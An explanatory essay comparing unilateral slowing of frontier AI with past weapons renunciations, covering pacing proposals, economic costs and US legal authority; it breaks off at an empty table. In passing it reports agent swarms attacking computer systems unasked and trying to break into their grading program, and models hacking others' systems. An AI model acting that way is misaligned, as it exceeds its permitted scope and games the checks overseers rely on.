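# How slowing frontier AI alone differs from giving up weapons

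## What is being compared when slowing AI is likened to giving up weapons?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Since at least 2023, researchers, executives and politicians have argued about whether to slow that work. A common objection is that whoever slows down first gives a rival an advantage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause for this reason in September 2026, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

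Despite the same objection, some governments have given up a weapon, or stopped testing or making it, while rivals kept theirs. People who want one country or company to slow AI on its own cite those cases as evidence that it can be done. Others reply that AI differs too much from a weapon for the cases to count. But "giving up weapons" and "slowing AI" each cover several acts, some of which match far better than others.

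### Weapons that states gave up on their own

A weapons renunciation is a state's decision to give up a type of weapon, or its development, without a matching commitment from rivals. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the broader term "unilateral initiatives" for steps that a state takes "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". Most of the governments involved hoped that others would follow but did not make it a condition.

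| Case | What the state gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Its biological arsenal and all offensive research | A treaty banning such weapons in 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and secretly broke |
| South African nuclear weapons, 1989–1991 | Six finished bombs | South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993 |
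| Swedish nuclear programme, 1960s | Advanced research towards a bomb; Sweden had built none | Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 |
| Swiss nuclear programme, 1969–1988 | Studies and plans for a bomb | Switzerland signed the treaty in 1969, ratified it in 1977 and ended its planning in 1988 |
| Nuclear test moratoria, 1958, 1985 and 1991–92 | Test explosions, but no warheads | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; the United States did not join the 1985 halt but began its own in 1992 |
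| Halts to chemical weapons production, United States 1969 and Soviet Union 1987 | New production, but no stockpiles | The United States resumed production in 1987; the two agreed to stop in 1990, and a global ban opened for signature in 1993 |

Some of these cases are less unilateral than others. Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa formalized their decisions by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. These cases still count as precedents because the existing nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

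The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 comes closest to a clean case. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, presented it as the outcome of a National Security Council meeting the week before. That meeting drew on a review that Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had begun in May. Bidgood and Revill recount that the president's scientific advisers reported that pathogens acted slowly, performed unpredictably in the field, stored poorly and added little to deterrence. The Council judged the programme's value for retaliation "not great". The United States kept its chemical weapons, which the Council rated more highly, and also had a large nuclear arsenal. Protests over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam added pressure, as did the fear that poorer states would acquire biological weapons.

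Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American officials saw signs that this position was softening, and in 1972 the two countries signed a convention on biological weapons alone. The United States had begun destroying its stocks in July 1971, and it invited the Soviet health minister to a converted facility. Sergei Rogov, who headed the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for American studies, said in a later interview that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered.

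The United States did not join Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, which began on 6 August 1985. He renewed it several times and ended it after a US test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during those 19 months. Ronald Reagan's officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly dropped it three years later. They also believed that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and had little to lose by stopping, while the United States was in the middle of building a new generation of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan privately and announced the halt on television the next day, which looked to the officials like a stunt.

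In 1991 Gorbachev declared another testing halt as part of a wider exchange of cuts with President George H. W. Bush. This time Congress responded with legislation for a one-year American halt, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has not resumed testing since. Both countries had largely completed their rearmament programmes by the early 1990s. Bidgood and Revill suggest from this contrast that unilateral steps are more viable once weapons development has levelled off, but they warn that three case studies can support only hypotheses.

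Even the 1990s halt to nuclear testing is less settled than it was. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article on the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty banning all nuclear tests, reports that 179 states have ratified the treaty but it is still not in force. The Russian newspaper says the current American administration's approach has now put the voluntary moratorium in question too. In 2025 Donald Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) say in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, that the order could be taken to mean explosions or only missile flights, and that later statements from the administration did not clarify which.

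A precedent can therefore "work" in two senses: the state may keep to its decision without becoming less safe, or rivals may follow. The American renunciation did well in the first sense. Its record in the second was mixed, since it led to a treaty but a rival went on making the weapons in secret. The United States did not join Gorbachev's first moratorium, although Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with reviving talks that led to the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. Anyone who cites these cases as precedents for AI needs to specify which kind of success they mean.

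### What slowing AI alone could mean

Unilateral restraint in AI means that one state or company slows or stops development without requiring others to do the same first. A company that holds back its next model binds nobody else, and its nearest competitors may be in the same city, whereas a government can bind every developer on its territory, leaving only foreign ones free. Every case in the table is one of restraint by a government that owned or directed the weapons programme it ended, so none is a real counterpart to restraint by a single AI company.

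The comparison also depends on whether a slowdown stops development (training stronger models and the research behind it) or deployment (using models that already exist). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime that acts almost entirely on development. It would limit the compute (processing power from specialised chips) that anyone may use in training, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes models more capable. People could keep using today's models, which are not catastrophically dangerous according to the paper. The weapons parallel is a test moratorium or a production halt, which leaves the existing arsenal in place. Nixon's decision went further and would correspond to deleting the existing models.

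Development and deployment overlap inside AI companies. When a company uses its newest model to help design the next one, it is deploying one model to develop another. A rule that covers only sales to customers would not cover this internal use.

Slowing AI can also differ from the weapons cases in degree. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a set or open-ended period, while pacing continues it at less than the greatest possible speed. The weapons cases all involve a complete stop, whether to testing, production or a whole programme. A precedent for pacing would be a government that unilaterally chose to develop a weapon more slowly, and the table contains no such case.

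### Amodei's pacing proposal and the case for an early pause

The leading proposal for pacing comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which then do the same. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet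 with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

He wants to use the time for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step. So the unilateral part of the September proposal gave outsiders a way to check promises about speed that companies might make later, but did not itself slow anything down.

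ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, also thought development needed to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but objected to the proposal coming from him, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf also doubted that the industry should police itself.

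In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its successors. This rule addresses the case where the line between deployment and development blurs because a company uses one model to develop the next.

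Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt the last point. His position may be somewhat flexible. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported in December that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, though he doubted that such an agreement could last.

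This time Anthropic did slow itself a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. The company would also try out a 14-day waiting period of the kind Amodei wants in law. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

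Amodei expects such steps to spread through what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because he finds the safety standard at the "top" woefully inadequate. He also thinks the same conduct draws others into a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

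The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a much sharper slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown at home cannot be enough. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. In one version of the deal, the group's Plan A as summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. If talks fail and China seems set on racing, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could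 without losing.

Lifland also estimated the effects of Amodei's measures, using the group's own forecasting model. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland suspects that this last figure is slightly too low, and all the figures are medians of very wide ranges. He and Amodei also mean different things by "slow". Amodei is measuring what Anthropic gives up against its competitors, which may be a lot, while Lifland is measuring when the danger arrives. A company can give up a lot without delaying the danger much.

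The early pause is much closer to a weapons precedent than the other proposal is. Like Gorbachev in 1985, its advocates would stop first, hope this persuades the other side, and keep the option of starting again. The pause therefore has the same weaknesses as his approach, above all a rival's suspicion that the offer is a manoeuvre.

### What scholars have taken from the nuclear comparison

Most writing that compares AI with weapons compares it with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) systematically reviewed 43 such works. She searched two large databases of scholarly articles, a preprint archive and the open web for works in English, and followed up their references. She included works whose main subject was AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that mentioned the analogy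 without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

Studies comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four areas. One group covers the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret and found that it had limited or ambiguous success at best. A larger group concerns international security. Researchers in this area mostly decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy. But they borrow ideas about deterrence and about controlling scarce inputs, treating chips as the counterpart of uranium. The third group concerns international institutions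 and agreements. Many of these works examine whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most emphasize that software is much harder to inspect than nuclear material. The last group concerns domestic safety regulation and draws on the licensing, liability and accident reporting of nuclear power. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic.

Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once considered equally radical ones. It also provides warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. We can learn even from a nuclear policy that would plainly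 fail for AI, but directly transferring a policy from one field to the other does require close similarity, in her view.

That distinction separates two arguments for unilateral restraint. The first is only that a great power has moved first before, so the idea is not absurd. This widens the range of options, and large differences between AI and weapons do little to weaken it. The second is that restraint would work for AI because it worked for weapons. This is a direct transfer, so anyone who argues it has to show that the cases are alike in the relevant ways. The review is of limited help in showing this, because none of its four areas is about states giving up weapons unilaterally, and the institutions it discusses most are schemes for joint control.

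### Which differences count

Hatz et al. list many differences: AI is software, it advances faster, private firms lead it, outsiders have trouble monitoring it, and the world does not agree on its dangers. Such a list is not enough to settle the comparison, because any two historical cases differ in countless ways. A difference matters only if it affects the reason a precedent worked. Checking this requires finding out why a particular state was able to stop, or why its rival followed, and then asking whether the same reason holds for frontier AI. If it does not, restraint may be harder than the precedent suggests, or sometimes easier.

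Experts and governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas after Hiroshima nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did. Several of the works in Hatz's review count this disagreement against an international agency for AI, and it is a serious obstacle for a body that many governments must join and fund. But the American renunciation of 1969 did not depend on such agreement. The officials who prepared it disagreed among themselves, and the Soviet Union was still resisting a separate treaty. The United States acted on its own assessment of its own weapons, and wider agreement came afterwards, partly as a result. The lack of a world consensus on AI is therefore a real difference, but it does not affect the reason the 1969 renunciation succeeded.

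The two cases also differ in whether a substitute exists. Nixon's advisers could recommend giving up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons, which were a far more reliable deterrent, so the country lost almost nothing it needed. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute. A state that stops developing it can keep using its existing models, but if a rival continues, those models will be older and weaker than the rival's, and no other technology does the same job better. Having a substitute was central to why the 1969 decision was easy to make and keep, and the lack of one makes restraint in AI harder.

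## Does AI's place in the civilian economy make restraint costlier?

When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he still had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and he had almost nothing to lose outside the armed forces because no hospital, farm or factory depended on the arsenal. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), which officials sent to the National Security Council two weeks before the decision, put the programme's total cost at $36.4 million a year. Research and testing took $29.4 million, a pilot production plant $5.5 million, and replacing decaying stocks $1.5 million.

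The American biological warfare programme used roughly 0.0036% of national output in 1969, which was about $1 trillion. Ending it saved less than that, because Nixon kept research into defences against biological attack (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). National Security Council staff described biological agents in a summary as "relatively inexpensive". The people with most to lose worked for the Army. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, later reported on the programme's civilian staff at Fort Detrick, its main research centre.

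Biology was already dual-use, meaning it had both civilian and military uses. The officials' report warned that a state could adapt some ordinary chemical and pharmaceutical plants to make warfare agents, and that important parts of the technology were openly available. Nixon still did not need to close any drug factories, because he drew the line by purpose. The United States would keep no biological weapons and would do research only for defence, which could include studying an offensive technique to protect against it. Civilian biology carried on as before. Restraint on a dual-use technology therefore hurts the civilian economy only when a state cannot stop the dangerous work without also stopping civilian work that people want.

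### How Sweden separated nuclear power from the bomb

Sweden had a harder job than the United States because it had deliberately built its bomb programme into its civilian nuclear programme. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a 1949 agreement between the country's defence research agency and AB Atomenergi, a majority state-owned nuclear company. The agency would design the weapon, and the company would build the reactors and a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. The agency's scientists were aiming for 100 tactical weapons.

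Sweden's choice of heavy-water reactors suited both electricity generation and a possible weapons program. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reactors that use it can run on natural uranium. Sweden had large deposits of natural uranium and hoped to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Jonter (2002), in *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, explains that by changing the fuel often, operators could have obtained weapons-grade plutonium from the same reactors that made electricity.

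Cheap American fuel then brought the two purposes into conflict. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. It did this partly to discourage bombs, since weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from these reactors' used fuel, and buyers had to promise not to use the uranium for weapons. A Swedish investigation in 1959 estimated that home-produced uranium would cost 70% more than American supplies. In 1966 the United States guaranteed Sweden uranium until 1996, enough to load its first six power reactors, again for peaceful use only. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In 1970 it abandoned its second heavy-water power station, at Marviken, before the reactor had ever operated.

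Sweden had reasons besides price to give up the bomb. Public support for it fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, and Washington opposed the project. The armed forces had other uses for the money, and the air force worried that nuclear weapons would leave it without a new fighter aircraft. Sweden was giving up a real option, because by 1968 it could have produced weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). But it did not have to give up nuclear power. It switched to a cheaper kind of reactor that was less suitable for making bombs, and today six reactors supply about 30% of its electricity.

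People often separate civilian from military nuclear technology by enrichment, the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.711%, according to a glossary from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. Fuel for light-water reactors starts at about 5%, according to the industry body WNTI. *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium*, from the American nuclear regulator NRC, defines highly enriched uranium as starting at 20%. Power companies don't need to go near that threshold, so inspectors can watch for it without disrupting electricity generation.

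This line would not have stopped Sweden, whose planned bomb used plutonium made from unenriched uranium. The decisive step for Sweden was reprocessing, and it never built a reprocessing plant. In a recent opinion piece in *The Spectator*, Wennstrom still names the lack of enrichment or reprocessing plants as the main hurdle to a Swedish bomb. In both cases, keeping civilian nuclear power separate from weapons depended on a physical step that a bomb-maker needs but someone who only wants electricity can do without.

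The AI counterpart of the light-water reactor would be a model that satisfies most customers but adds little to the danger. There may be a market for such a model. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that users do not always choose the most intelligent model, because they also care about price, speed, style and reliability. A developer could compete on those qualities while holding back on capability. Sweden, however, could buy its safer technology from a country far ahead of it. A state that leads in AI would have no such supplier if it slowed down, though it could offer its own models to countries that agree not to build stronger ones.

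### Can military and civilian AI be separated?

A developer trains a general-purpose model once, and customers adapt it with instructions, data and other software. The same model can summarize a patient's records, write a company's accounting software and help an army plan its deliveries. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that models that assist in drug design may also help someone create a new pathogen. Nuclear technology has a much narrower range of uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) observes that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in every sector, and that most of these uses are likely to be commercial or in military work other than weapons.

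Programming skill is the hardest capability to restrict. A model that writes and corrects programs well is valuable to almost any large business. The same skill helps an attacker find flaws in other people's programs and helps an AI company build its next model. A developer might remove detailed knowledge of pathogens from a model and lose few customers, but removing programming skill would take away much of what customers pay for.

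In the single-author working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with earlier weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is in the worst position on every one. The ratings are verbal labels, which the table below shortens.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
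| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable by enrichment | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Cost to reputation | High | High | Low; leading brings prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Years |
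| Economic and military motives | Military only | Military only | Both at once |

The eight rows overlap as objections. Three of them (strategic value, inseparability and joint motives) rest largely on the fact that AI is useful to businesses as well as armies, so Dasdan counts that fact about three times. Some of the nuclear labels are also too simple. Enrichment would not have distinguished the civilian side of the Swedish programme from the military side, and "military only" does not describe a country that wanted reactors for electricity and kept them compatible with making a bomb. The comparison also concerns whether many countries could agree on limits, which is a different problem from whether one of them could bear the losses of slowing down first.

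His central claim is that military and civilian AI are "completely inseparable". This is largely right for the underlying model, because armies would want the same abilities that businesses buy, but it is much too strong for finished military systems. A drone that chooses its own targets also needs sensors, explosives, targeting data and an armed service willing to use it. A government can prohibit such a system, or refuse to buy it, without affecting the software in a hospital. Whether a rival could verify that it had done so is a separate question.

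Dasdan cites as evidence the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how hard restraint becomes for countries already at war. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose models because, as he acknowledges, people still pilot most of the drones remotely.

He also argues that a country could stop military AI only by stopping economic AI, which would be "suicidal for a nation's productivity". This would follow if the aim were to end every military use, but neither Amodei nor the AI Futures Project proposes that. They would slow or stop the development of stronger models for everyone and let hospitals and armies keep the models they already have. Such a policy has to separate new models from existing ones, which is far easier than separating civilian from military uses. Any limit on stronger models would still hold back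 their use in medicine and business, a side effect that Nixon avoided by drawing his line according to purpose.

### How much money is at stake

Much more money is involved than in 1969. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion of combined capital spending that year, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about 1.6% of US output, which is roughly $32 trillion. The biological weapons programme took 0.0036%, so the companies' share is more than 400 times as large. A programme with that smaller share would cost a little over $1 billion a year today.

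The comparison is rough. Some of the $500 billion will go on warehouses, ordinary computing or buildings abroad, and the total leaves out every other American company that invests in AI. The comparison also does not measure what a slowdown would cost, since a country that spent less on AI could put some of the money and labour to other uses. It is a better guide to the opposition a slowdown would face. In 1969 taxpayers were paying for a weapon that the Pentagon's civilian leaders no longer wanted, so ending it saved money. Investors in AI expect a profit, and much of that profit depends on models that do not exist yet.

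A sudden stop could also do damage beyond delay. If companies cancelled a third of that $500 billion in one year, spending equal to about 0.5% of national output would disappear before anything replaced it. The loss to US output would be smaller, because part of the money pays for imported equipment and companies could use many of the planned chips to run existing models. A gradual slowdown announced well in advance would avoid much of the shock, since companies could adjust before ordering chips or starting construction.

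### Delayed gains and lost gains

Advocates of a slowdown can fairly say that the economy would keep its existing AI models, as it would under the regime in *The Closing Window*. Many of those models' benefits have yet to arrive. As Makrehchi says of general-purpose technologies, productivity gains grow when organizations also supply suitable data and redesign their work. Firms could keep doing this during a pause, and developers could make existing models cheaper and more reliable, provided the rules distinguished this from making them more capable.

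A slowdown postpones the additional benefit of stronger models. Suppose that AI eventually raises yearly output by a fraction G and then has no further effect. If a slowdown delays the whole process by D years, the total loss is D × G times one year's output. This holds however gradually the gains arrive, because the delay shifts the whole curve of gains over time to the right by D years, and the area between the old and new curves is D times their final height.

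Choosing G is harder. The economist Daron Acemoglu cautiously estimated a total gain of about 0.55% over ten years, which Dasdan misreports as 0.55% a year. With G at 0.55%, a one-year delay would cost the United States a one-time sum of about $176 billion. If the gain were 0.55% every year, G would reach about 5.6% after a decade and the loss would be about $1.8 trillion. Acemoglu made his estimate well before the models of 2026, so it is better treated as a low case than as a forecast. If AI eventually doubled output, a year's delay would cost as much as the whole economy now produces in a year.

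These sums overstate the cost of slowing the frontier because they count a delay to every benefit of AI, including those of existing models. They are also based on a delay of a full year. Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei wants in law would delay the automation of AI research by only about two months. If it also delayed all of AI's economic benefits by two months, the loss would be about $30 billion in Acemoglu's low case and $300 billion in the higher one. But if AI permanently raised the rate of growth, the economy would never catch up to where it would have been without the delay, and the loss would keep growing.

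People who want to slow AI because they expect it to become immensely powerful soon have to accept that the benefits they postpone may also be immense. Delay is less of a worry for someone who expects AI to be a modest technology, but that person also has less reason to think it dangerous enough to slow. Renouncing a biological weapon involved no such trade-off, because a more powerful germ would not have brought economic benefits.

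Delaying a medical advance is a permanent loss for patients who die before it arrives, even if the economy still benefits later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If stronger models eventually led to treatments that prevented one death in a hundred, delaying those treatments by a year would result in about 600,000 more deaths. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true number.

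Existing models can continue to help with drug research, which reduces the loss from a slowdown. Long clinical trials do not reduce it, because even if a drug spends eight years in trials, finding it a year later means that patients get it a year later. But if there are already more promising drugs than researchers can test, a slower supply of new candidates would do little harm, and money for trials would save more lives than a better model. A slowdown would also postpone any help that stronger models could give to someone designing a pathogen.

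### Who would pay

Slowing frontier AI would hurt some groups more than others. AI companies and their investors would lose money first, followed by the firms that build data centres and supply equipment. People who are seriously ill have more to lose from a delay than those who can wait. Some workers might gain. Makrehchi expects AI, like industrialization, to displace people before the benefits spread widely, and recommends rapid retraining and insurance against lost wages. A slowdown would give governments more time to organize both.

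If only one country slows, its citizens may not have to wait for all the gains, because they may be able to buy stronger models from abroad. Some industry commentators, cited by Arbel and Tokson, say that customers increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch according to cost and convenience. Arbel and Tokson see strong arguments on both sides and find it hard to know whether any company will gain a lasting advantage. They still conclude, partly because knowledge about AI spreads so quickly, that a national lead is worth less and lasts for less time than politicians suppose. They list measured pacing among the options that talk of a race has hidden. If customers do switch easily, they could leave within days when a company holds back, so restraint might hurt the company a great deal while hurting the country little.

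This argument is weaker for hospitals, banks and government offices, which may be unwilling to trust a rival country's model with sensitive data and would then have to wait along with everyone else. Arbel and Tokson were also writing in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer. They accept that recursive self-improvement could make a lead last if the gains grew exponentially, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. If they are wrong, a country that slows alone could lose much more than a few years of sales.

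## Can a government renounce what private companies build?

Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme by order because the government owned it. He announced the decision on 25 November 1969, and Kissinger sent it to the secretaries of state and defence as National Security Decision Memorandum 35, which also required the Defense Department to recommend what to do with the existing weapons. Nixon needed no new law, and nobody outside the government had property at stake that might have given them grounds to sue.

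The order applied to a handful of military sites. Scientists developed the agents at Fort Detrick in Maryland, workers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced and stored them, and the Army tested them at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Universities and private firms did some of the research under contract, so the Army could end their part by no longer paying them.

Carrying out Nixon's decision took about three years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army did not begin destroying its stocks until 1971, more than a year after the announcement. Nixon also turned much of Fort Detrick over to cancer research, a change he announced there in October 1971. Army scientists stayed on to work on defences, so the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention*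 (2012) overstates the change by describing it as an end to all the research.

In 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA officers had disobeyed the order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. The order did not apply outside the government, and Congress did not make it a crime for anyone in the United States to develop or possess a biological weapon until 1990, 15 years after the country ratified the convention. The delay mattered little because no company was selling anthrax weapons.

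Private companies build all the leading American AI models, so a president who wanted to give up frontier AI would have no government programme to cancel. He would have to stop companies from running a lawful business, which would require authority from Congress. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952, when it ruled that Harry Truman could not seize private steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War.

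### What a president can do under existing law

Donald Trump's administration tested the limits of its authority in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which expressly did not authorise officials to require licences for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad, against Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

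The law firm Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Spencer Fane, another law firm, notes that customers had no warning and that the government acted because of a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again.

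Lawyers disagree about whether this was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when it happens inside the country. But someone who types a question into a model on Anthropic's servers receives only an answer, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. The essay also considers whether the department could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead.

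The episode affected other companies too. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a full launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that such requests are voluntary "in name only" once the government has shown what it can do to a company. Earlier in the year, Tom's Hardware had reported in *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* that no law allowed the government to require safety reviews before a release, but by July the government was getting them anyway.

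All of these measures controlled who could use a finished model. The June order limited deployment but left Anthropic free to train a stronger model. It could have slowed development indirectly, because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers and the order could have cut them off from the models they were working on. A president who wanted to stop development itself would have to stretch export law much further, because a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff is not exporting anything.

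Other existing powers also work indirectly. The government can refuse to buy from a company, which hurts one that sells to federal agencies. If a president finds a threat to national defence, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows him to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and shield them from competition law. Such agreements could help companies that already want to slow down together, but would not compel one that refused.

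### The White House accord

Trump has preferred promises to rules. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new official name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, is not among them.

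Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check those controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the arrangement. Companies should also keep their models from breaking into other people's computer systems, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of these practices and the safeguards did not always work.

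The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a first board review by then. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

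Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. A company that breaks it faces no specific penalty, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers about their practices. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

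No signatory to the accord promised to build less or more slowly. An auditor could find that a company's controls are excellent while the company develops stronger models as fast as it can. The accord is therefore not a renunciation, although the auditors and board committees could be useful later if the government set a limit on speed.

### What would need a new law

A general limit on development would need an act of Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial proposals that members had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

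| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
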